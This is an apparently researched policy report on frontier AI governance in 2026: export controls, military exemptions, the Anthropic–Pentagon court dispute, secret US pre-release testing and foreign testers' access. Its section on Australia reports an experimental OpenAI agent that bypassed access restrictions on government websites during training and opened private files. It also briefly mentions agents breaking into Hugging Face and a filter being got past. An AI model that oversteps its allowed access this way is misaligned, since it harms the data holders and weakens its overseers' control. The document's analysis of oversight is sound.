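Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. PGP, a free encryption program by the American Phil Zimmermann, reached other countries soon after its release in 1991. Supporters later exported its code by printing it in books, which the controls did not cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, at least 167 of which used strong encryption. The Clinton administration dropped most of the controls in January 2000.

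In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that US export controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad. That helped American intelligence agencies read foreign messages. But the committee also found that the controls left Americans with less protection, because many companies didn't want to make and support two versions of a product and sold the weaker one to everyone.

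The weak encryption also lasted longer than the policy. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites, including the National Security Agency's public site, still accepted the old export-strength keys, which attackers could exploit.

Frontier models differ from encryption in two ways that strengthen the case for controls. A few good programmers could write an encryption product from published mathematics, but training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, so foreign competitors should take longer to appear. Encryption also mainly protects its user, while a model that writes exploits can harm other people, which gives governments a better reason to delay foreign access. But the encryption controls lasted for years because good foreign products were scarce at first, whereas open-weight models are already only months behind frontier models.

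### Narrower tools

Officials made exceptions to the encryption controls. From 1997 they let approved banks use full-strength encryption with customers abroad. Lutnick's list of approved organisations was a similar compromise. A government also has other ways to reduce the danger without closing a model to everyone.

| Tool | What it could prevent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetting of staff | Theft of weights and secrets by employees | A check at hiring misses people whom a rival recruits later |
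| Checks on customers | False identities and careless resellers | Checks are slow, and a well-prepared front company may pass |
| Limits on one capability | Harmful use by anyone, American or foreign | Filters also block legitimate defensive work |
| Graduated orders | Unnecessary shutdowns | They lose time if the danger is real and urgent |

Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, argue that American laboratories can protect national security and still recruit the world's best researchers if they vet people according to risk. An engineer who can copy a model's weights would face closer checks than a designer who can't, regardless of nationality.

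In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets while he was secretly working with Chinese companies. A ban on foreign staff would have stopped him, but a background check at hiring would probably have found nothing, because he joined Google years before the theft. Regular checks for outside jobs and unusual copying would have been more likely to catch him, and they would also apply to an American who did the same thing.

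Developers can check what an account does as well as who owns it. A company that sends a model more than a million messages a day leaves a pattern, even if it spreads them over many accounts. Anthropic's count of the Alibaba traffic suggests that developers can detect large-scale copying, though perhaps only after much of it has happened. Since distillation may account for several months of the Chinese catch-up, better detection could delay rivals for longer than the June order did, and it would not restrict ordinary foreign users.

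A limit on one capability would have suited the June dispute well. Officials said they were worried about cyberattacks, so they could have asked Anthropic to refuse a wider range of cyber requests from everyone while it worked on a fix. Anthropic could have done that without knowing anyone's citizenship. The limit would have inconvenienced security researchers, as Anthropic's later classifier did programmers, but lawyers and schools could have carried on as before. However, it would have depended on a filter that worked, and the dispute began because Amazon had got past one.

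Rasser wants Congress to create an agency to review the security of frontier models, with emergency legal powers and remedies in proportion to the problem. In June, such an agency could have started by giving independent testers a day or two to try to reproduce Amazon's finding. If they confirmed it, the agency could have ordered a filter for that kind of request. It could have suspended new accounts if the filter failed, and closed the model only if the danger continued. If an attack was already under way, the agency would have to skip the early steps. Rasser expects critics to say that industry or politicians would capture such an agency. He answers that officials in June were already acting on one company's unvalidated claim.

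None of these tools would stop a rival from building an equally good model, though limits on chips might slow it down. When the US government threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require permits for exporting them, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. Renting servers is harder to control. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers, and planned to fly home with the result. Closing that route would affect far fewer people than banning every foreign user, but it would do nothing about GLM-5.3, which is already on other people's computers.

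## Whether military and security uses can stay outside shared rules

The 22 leaders who called for common rules in September 2026 did not settle whether those rules would bind armies and intelligence agencies. Most existing agreements on AI do not bind them, because they contain a security exemption, a clause that leaves military, defence or national-security activity outside a law or treaty. Such a clause excludes much of the use of frontier models, because security agencies are among the earliest users. The NSA, for example, had access to Claude Mythos Preview when most companies did not.

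### What the exemptions leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, exempts AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private contractors as well as government agencies. Under an explanatory note at the front of the Act, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes has to comply, but an army that buys a civilian product and uses it for defence does not. If a police force later takes over a military system, the Act applies to the police. Lawmakers had little choice but to include some exemption, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

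The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence entirely. States need not apply the convention to national security activities, such as intelligence work, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, human rights and democratic institutions. The article also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

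Trade law has a much older exemption. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), from 1947, lets a state take any action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" in certain situations. These include trade in arms, supplies for a military establishment, and war "or other emergency in international relations". For decades, governments disagreed about whether "which it considers" made each state the only judge of its own case.

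### How far a state can judge its own case

In 2016 Russia stopped many Ukrainian goods from crossing its territory to reach Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). Russia replied that it was protecting its essential security and that nobody could review its decision. The United States, which was not a party to the case, agreed that outsiders could not review it.

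In April 2019 the WTO panel in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* rejected that argument. It gave the state a different amount of freedom on each part of the clause:

- The panel decides for itself whether a war or other emergency exists, because that is a question of fact.
- The state decides what its essential security interests are, but it must act in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. It has to explain more when the situation is further from armed conflict.
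- The state also decides what is necessary, as long as its action is not an implausible way to protect those interests.

Russia still won, because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. But other states have failed similar tests. In 2020 a panel found that Saudi Arabia could not use an equivalent clause to excuse its failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster, because the failure had no plausible connection to its quarrel with Qatar. In 2022 another panel found that no emergency justified American tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States appealed to the WTO's appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect.

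The WTO's agreement on services contains a nearly identical exception, which would probably matter more for a hosted model. Under the 2019 test, Washington could defend the June order against China fairly easily by pointing to military tension. Washington would find it harder to name an emergency that justified cutting off a hospital in Norway, although it could repeat the argument about diversion through friendly countries. That argument might pass, since plausibility is a low bar. Even so, Lutnick would have had to explain more than he did in his letter.

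### One model for hospitals and armies

These exemptions mostly classify AI by its use. That works for a missile's guidance system, which has only one use. But a general-purpose model is trained and tested for months before any customer uses it, and some of the dangers arise during that period, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If both a hospital and an army will later use the same model, its use doesn't determine which rules should govern that testing.

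The AI Act partly deals with this problem. Article 2(3) exempts "systems", the products people use, while another chapter regulates general-purpose models. On that wording, a developer that offers a very capable model in Europe must evaluate it, secure it and report serious incidents even if an army is one of its customers. But those duties begin when a developer puts a model on the European market, so a developer that trained a model only for a defence ministry would probably avoid them, even though such a model could break out of a test just as easily.

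Civilian and military versions can also have quite different safeguards. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection for commercial Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes stop harmful activity, and requires users to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov, which national-security agencies have used since March 2025, has a monitor that scores prompts for risk but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence.

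Government users can have good reasons for wanting different safeguards. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that commercial Claude refused some of its prompts. The court order includes no examples, but legitimate questions about disease can easily resemble questions about biological weapons. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

A looser filter for a vetted agency is therefore easy to justify, but it is much harder to see why a military customer would need the developer to skip tests for deception during training or contain the model less carefully.

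### What Washington requires of its suppliers

The Trump administration has focused on preventing suppliers from refusing or interrupting military work. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

President Trump signed a broader memorandum on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a system American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It doesn't contain the phrase "all lawful purposes", but a supplier that kept a right to cut off certain uses would struggle to comply. A week later, Lutnick's order exposed foreign customers to the kind of sudden cut-off that the memorandum was meant to prevent for American forces.

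Agencies must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year. Under the memorandum, agencies should favour adapting commercial and open-source models, and should buy the most advanced ones quickly from several suppliers. Using several suppliers reduces their dependence on any one company, but adapting existing models means many military systems will start from the ones civilians use.

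Trump's memorandum replaced one President Biden signed in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the civil-liberties group EPIC, says the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does require agencies to test their systems and keep them controllable, and it forbids unlawful surveillance.

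Much therefore depends on what counts as lawful. Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets on their own. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) says the update could radically change the American approach. The laws of war would still apply, including the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. But a supplier that accepts all lawful uses also accepts future policies it has not seen.

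### Anthropic's two restrictions

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use of Claude, according to the California court. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which covered mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

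Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

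Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to replace them. Hegseth told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company, including non-military work. The formal designation followed in early March.

The Pentagon's central argument is that authority over military decisions belongs with elected leaders and the officers under them, because they answer for those decisions and a private company does not. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Amodei, added that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. He said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to request an exception, which he saw as a demand for an approval role. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the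 use of Claude in an operation, though Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He says a company may decline the government's business, but that military forces face uncertainty when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

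Anthropic said it was describing the limits of its product. It did not think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, it argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI can do things existing law was not written to address. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

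The evidence supporting Michael's fear of remote interference is poor. Neither side disputes that Anthropic can't access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Michael wrote to Amodei on 4 March that "we are very close here", two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. The argument about authority is more serious and doesn't depend on sabotage. A general can't rely on a tool when planning if its maker may forbid its use for the next task. But the Pentagon could have solved that problem by choosing another supplier, without telling its contractors to avoid Anthropic.

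### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She also rejected the designation under one of the two laws, 10 USC 3252, which Congress passed to protect sensitive systems from sabotage by adversaries. She accepted, however, that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

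In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the second designation, made under 41 USC 4713. It cited a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

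Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered authorised. He said the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented and did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

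Katsas's concern had a better factual basis than Michael's fear of a remote off switch, because developers do train models to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test how each model responds before deployment, which should catch many refusals, but no test can cover every order a soldier might give.

For now the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and can stop contractors from using it in their work for the department, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending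 on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

The majority's reading could create a problem for international rules. Suppose a treaty required developers to train every frontier model to refuse help with certain attacks. A company that obeyed would build in restrictions the Pentagon might not want, and could therefore look like a supply-chain risk. The treaty would need to say whether military versions were exempt, or Congress would have to change the law.

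### Separate agreements on military AI

Governments have tried to make rules for military AI in separate talks. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. The United States and China both supported the first summit's nonbinding call to action. About 60 countries endorsed a more detailed plan in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

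The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in 2023. States that endorse it promise to review the legality of these systems, test them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. By the end of 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The declaration is not binding, and each state judges its own compliance.

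More states support action on autonomous weapons. The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution about them in 2023. The United Nations listed Russia and India among the states that voted against it and China among those that abstained. Later counts appear in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) and in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, a report by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

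| Committee vote | In favour | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |

The same group counts 163 states in favour of what appears to be the 2026 resolution. Support has hardly changed in four years, but these resolutions aren't binding, so a state can vote for one without changing its plans.

The United States supported a UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one the next year, together with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US delegation called any move towards global governance of military AI "unwelcome and unhelpful", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United States and other nuclear powers also voted against a resolution on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, which passed by 115 votes to 8, according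 to TRANSCEND Media Service's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems*.

Talks on an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties. In early September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons (Geo News, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). That gave supporters of rules some hope for the convention's review conference in November, where Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed starting negotiations.

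At UN talks on AI "killer robots", the parties agreed on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted regulation, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it (Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026)). The convention governing the talks works by consensus, so one objection can block an agreement. Russia's procedural objections alone forced officials to cancel several formal meetings that week (The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026)).

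Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called the two-year mandate a concrete result. It at least gives the negotiators a date. But states have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014, and activists say some armed drones have already struck targets on their own.

### What an exemption costs

The stalemate in Geneva is good evidence that states sometimes need exemptions to reach an agreement. The same few states would probably resist a treaty on frontier models that tried to govern military use. The United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention, with its exemptions, in 2024. States have sometimes accepted binding limits on their armies, as they did when they banned chemical weapons in 1993 and let inspectors into military sites. But most of them had little use for chemical weapons, and the leading powers expect AI to be very useful.

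A made-up example shows how a military exemption might affect the risk of accidents. Suppose ten projects are training frontier models, each with a 2% chance of a serious accident in a year, and common safety rules would cut that chance to 0.2%. The expected number of accidents is 0.2 a year without rules and 0.02 if the rules cover all ten projects. If three military projects are exempt, it is 0.074 (3 × 0.02 + 7 × 0.002), so the rules still remove nearly two thirds of the risk. A treaty with this exemption would be well worth having if the alternative were no treaty.

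An exemption also gives developers a reason to call their work military. If four more projects took defence contracts to escape the rules, the expected number of accidents would rise to 0.146, and the rules would remove only about a quarter of the risk. The exempt projects might also be the most dangerous, since governments want the strongest models for defence.

A narrower exemption could avoid much of this by leaving military uses outside the treaty but applying common rules to the development of every frontier model. The rules would cover how developers contain each model, test it for loss of control and protect its weights. In his memorandum, Trump already asks for reliable and controllable systems, so these rules would not obviously conflict with what the Pentagon wants. Governments would resist sharing test results, because they can reveal what a secret model can do.

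Older treaties preserve some duties without exposing military secrets. The 1944 convention on civil aviation exempts military aircraft but requires states to consider the safety of civilian aircraft when they make rules for military ones. Under the safeguards that support the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a state without nuclear weapons may remove nuclear material from inspection to power a submarine. It must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency, promise not to use the material in weapons, and keep the agency informed of how much is outside inspection, but it does not have to reveal how the submarine works.

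An AI treaty could similarly require a state to declare that it has an exempt project and roughly how much computing power the project uses, and to warn others if a model escapes its control. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material before it leaves and after it comes back, but a similar check would not reveal that a model's weights had been copied, because copying leaves the original unchanged.

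## Whether secret national testing can serve other countries

In the United States, an intelligence agency decides which civilian models need a security review before release. President Trump gave that job to the director of the NSA in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026. The tests are classified. If they show that a model can break into hospital networks, hospitals in Canada and Kenya are in danger too, but the order doesn't give their governments a right to be told.

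### What Executive Order 14409 requires

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for benchmarking "advanced cyber capabilities", using standard tests that let officials compare one model with another. A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director sets the threshold in consultation with White House and cybersecurity officials, and may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

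Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, who get early access so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which could be weeks before the public gets it, though people often describe the period as a review before public release. An earlier draft, which Trump abruptly decided not to sign, would have allowed up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*.

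The tests cover only cyber abilities. Under the order's text, a model that could help someone design a pathogen would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore impose its export licence on Anthropic ten days later without contradicting the order.

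### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework at the start of August and went through it with selected companies at the White House on 4 August. They do not plan to publish it, although the order classifies only the tests and the threshold. A White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

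Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

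The framework excludes open-weight models, which is partly realistic because the US government has little control over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, who advises companies on AI policy, said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). But the exclusion seems to cover American open-weight models too, and it is hard to see why, since testing before release matters most for a model that nobody can recall afterwards.

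The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

### Whether the review is a licence

Many critics think the voluntary review is a licence in practice. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the government now decides what standards new models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. His best evidence is GPT-5.6. After the model's limited first release, Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for the broad launch.

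In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report reposted by ChinaTechNews, sources said the administration had begun to choose which organisations could use the newest models. The companies had previously made that choice themselves, Anthropic through Project Glasswing and OpenAI through a similar programme, Daybreak. A White House official denied that the government approves releases.

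Secrecy itself puts pressure on developers. The newsletter writer hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer who doesn't know the threshold has to approach the government to learn whether its model is covered.

The government's defence is that a developer can still legally refuse. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, agrees that without a statute the government can't force companies to hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act. But a developer that refused would risk getting an export-control letter from Commerce, and after June few would want to do that. For the leading American companies, "licensing" is probably a fair description.

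A real licensing law might treat developers better. De Mooy wants a fixed maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power. She also wants written reasons and a right of appeal. Fortune (2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected on X that the country can't have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Foreign governments would have no vote on a published law either, but they could read it and plan around it.

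### Whether developers can show models to foreign governments

On 13 October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unresolved whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The executive order doesn't forbid using secret American testing to serve other countries. But it lets American officials examine a model before "other trusted partners" do, and it never defines those partners. If Britain's AI Security Institute counts as one, a developer in the scheme would be expected to let the Americans go first. If it doesn't, the order doesn't address its access. The stated purpose of early access is to protect critical infrastructure, which suggests that the drafters were thinking more of American power companies and banks than of foreign testers. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) could not establish whether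 any foreign government would qualify. The European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond.

In September, the White House asked the UK AI Security Institute to wait for a US review before testing models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes the reason given: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute for the second time in a month, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The US reversed its position in October, and developers can now give Britain early access without displeasing the US government, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

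The framework more likely leaves the decision about sharing to officials than bans it. If it plainly banned sharing, the White House would have had less need to make a separate request in September.

Testers who go second also have less time. Suppose a developer has a model ready 40 days before its planned public release. If American officials test it first for 30 days, British testers get ten days instead of the 40 they could have had by starting at the same time. If Japan or the European Commission then had to wait for Britain to finish, they would have almost no time unless the developer postponed the release.

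### What foreign testers have had

The British institute has had the best access of any foreign tester. It tested Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release, and it publishes many of its results. On 1 December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved its hardest cyberattack test, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that produces sensitive research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* reports that the institute took five months to build and secure the test. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours, without human help.

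The simulated company had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result doesn't show that a member of the public could attack a real company in an afternoon. But the institute thinks the models can probably do more than it has seen. If a test takes five months to build and a model beats it the first time it is used, few governments will be able to keep writing their own tests.

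The institute has no legal power to demand a model, so it depends on cooperation. The European Commission has legal powers but has had more trouble getting access. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios article reposted by Ya Libnan, reports that in early July the Commission was still negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, although it already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

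Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from a developer. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. It can ask for access to the source code. Developers that refuse can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

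RUSI contrasts these powers, which are set out in a public statute, with the classified American threshold. But the powers apply only to models on the European market, so the Commission would have little power to inspect a model that a developer was still testing in California or supplied only to American partners.

RUSI also notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The British institute can't fine anyone for what it finds, which may be one reason developers give it access. It may be hard for one office to have the power to punish developers and still get information from them voluntarily.

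### What secrecy protects and what it costs

Officials have good reasons to keep some of this testing secret. Published questions can end up in a model's training data, and the choice of tests could show which systems American officials think are weak. A test may also produce working exploits for flaws that nobody has fixed.

But secret information can leak. The NSA is widely believed to have developed EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Windows, and reportedly used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017, a month after Microsoft issued a fix. In May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. Britain had no say in how long the NSA kept the flaw secret. The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering sensitive details about models in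 federal systems could create a new target for attackers.

The risks and benefits depend on what officials share:

| Information | Risk of sharing it | What another government could do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The threshold for review | Developers may adjust a model to stay just below it | Prepare for models that exceed it |
| The overall result | Rivals learn which models are worth stealing | Warn banks and hospitals |
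| The test itself | It may leak into training data or reveal weak points | Repeat the test and check the verdict |
| Exploits found during the test | Anyone who obtains them can attack | Help software makers fix the flaws |

Officials could publish thresholds and overall results without releasing the tests or any exploits found. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The British institute publishes overall results without explaining how to carry out an attack. Allies could exchange the tests under security agreements, and exploits should go only to the people who can fix the software.

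Sharing would help the Americans as well. Suppose one team's tests miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If a second team uses different tests with the same error rate, and the errors are independent, both teams will miss it only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). A second team that unknowingly repeats the first team's tests adds much less. Teams that keep their methods from each other can't know whether they are duplicating tests.

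De Mooy also cites a report that, a few days after Trump signed the order, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. CAISI published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July, so any such instruction must have had exceptions. If the exceptions covered only Chinese models, other countries would read American warnings about China's models and nothing about America's own. They would have reason to suspect that CAISI was helping to promote American products.

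Secret testing can still help other countries indirectly. The order also created a clearinghouse, which the White House launched in mid-July, where officials and companies check software flaws and distribute patches. Foreign governments could accept considerable secrecy about the tests if they received the fixes at the same time as American users.

### An OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare data

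In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI agent was collecting public health data about Australia during a training run. It bypassed access restrictions on a government website with statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened private files. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent accessed three government websites, while UA.News' summary of a Guardian report lists Services Australia, which administers Medicare, and three other systems. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no sign that the agent had obtained anyone's personal data, and called the effect on privacy minor.

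OpenAI did not discover the breach until August. It told Australia on 10 September by writing to a low-level public email inbox, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. Defence Minister Richard Marles had met Altman about a week earlier, before the government had any formal notice. Albanese made the breach public on 23 September.

Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister responsible for technology, said that incident reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's report met none of these requirements. The next day, the government set up a task force to look for gaps in the law and check whether OpenAI had broken it. Officials thought it unlikely that the company had. The federal police later said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

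A parliamentary committee was already studying AI. In October its Labor chair and Liberal deputy chair wrote to Albanese to recommend independent safety audits, in which experts would get access to companies' systems and report risks to the government. They also wanted companies that train frontier models in Australia to give early access to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. The early-access requirement would not cover most frontier models, because developers train them outside Australia, but it could become more useful if Australia attracts the data centres it wants.

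On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. It promised mandatory safety and security standards and a regulator that can test models and impose large penalties. It is considering requiring developers to maintain safety controls from development through to use, manage serious risks, report incidents promptly, admit independent evaluators and publish their safety plans. Officials will also study a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Little of this is law yet. The government wants the standards ready by the end of the year and expects Parliament to pass the legislation in early 2027.

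American pre-release testing would probably not have prevented the breach. Officials want to test models that are almost ready for release, but this agent escaped during training. They also test whether a model can hack, not whether it will hack when asked to collect statistics. Australia might therefore have had no warning even if it had received every classified result.

Even a strict reporting deadline would have solved only part of the problem, because most of the delay probably came before anyone noticed what the agent was doing. The breach happened in June and OpenAI noticed it in August, one to three months later. The email followed 10 to 40 days after that.

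### Outside auditors

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which partly addresses this problem. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and use, and to ensure that the models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

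The accord is voluntary, though its signatories accept that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later. The auditors report to the company's board, and the accord gives no government a right to see their reports. A foreign government therefore benefits only if the auditor prevents a breach or publishes its findings.

OpenAI has taken some steps towards publication. In November it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, citing the accord as one reason. IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these groups can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. METR's examination could catch problems that American government testers would miss, because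 its assessors can see how a model behaves during training.

OpenAI chose its own assessors, and they will look at only part of its work. Still, a public report from METR might be more useful to Australia than a classified assessment from the NSA.

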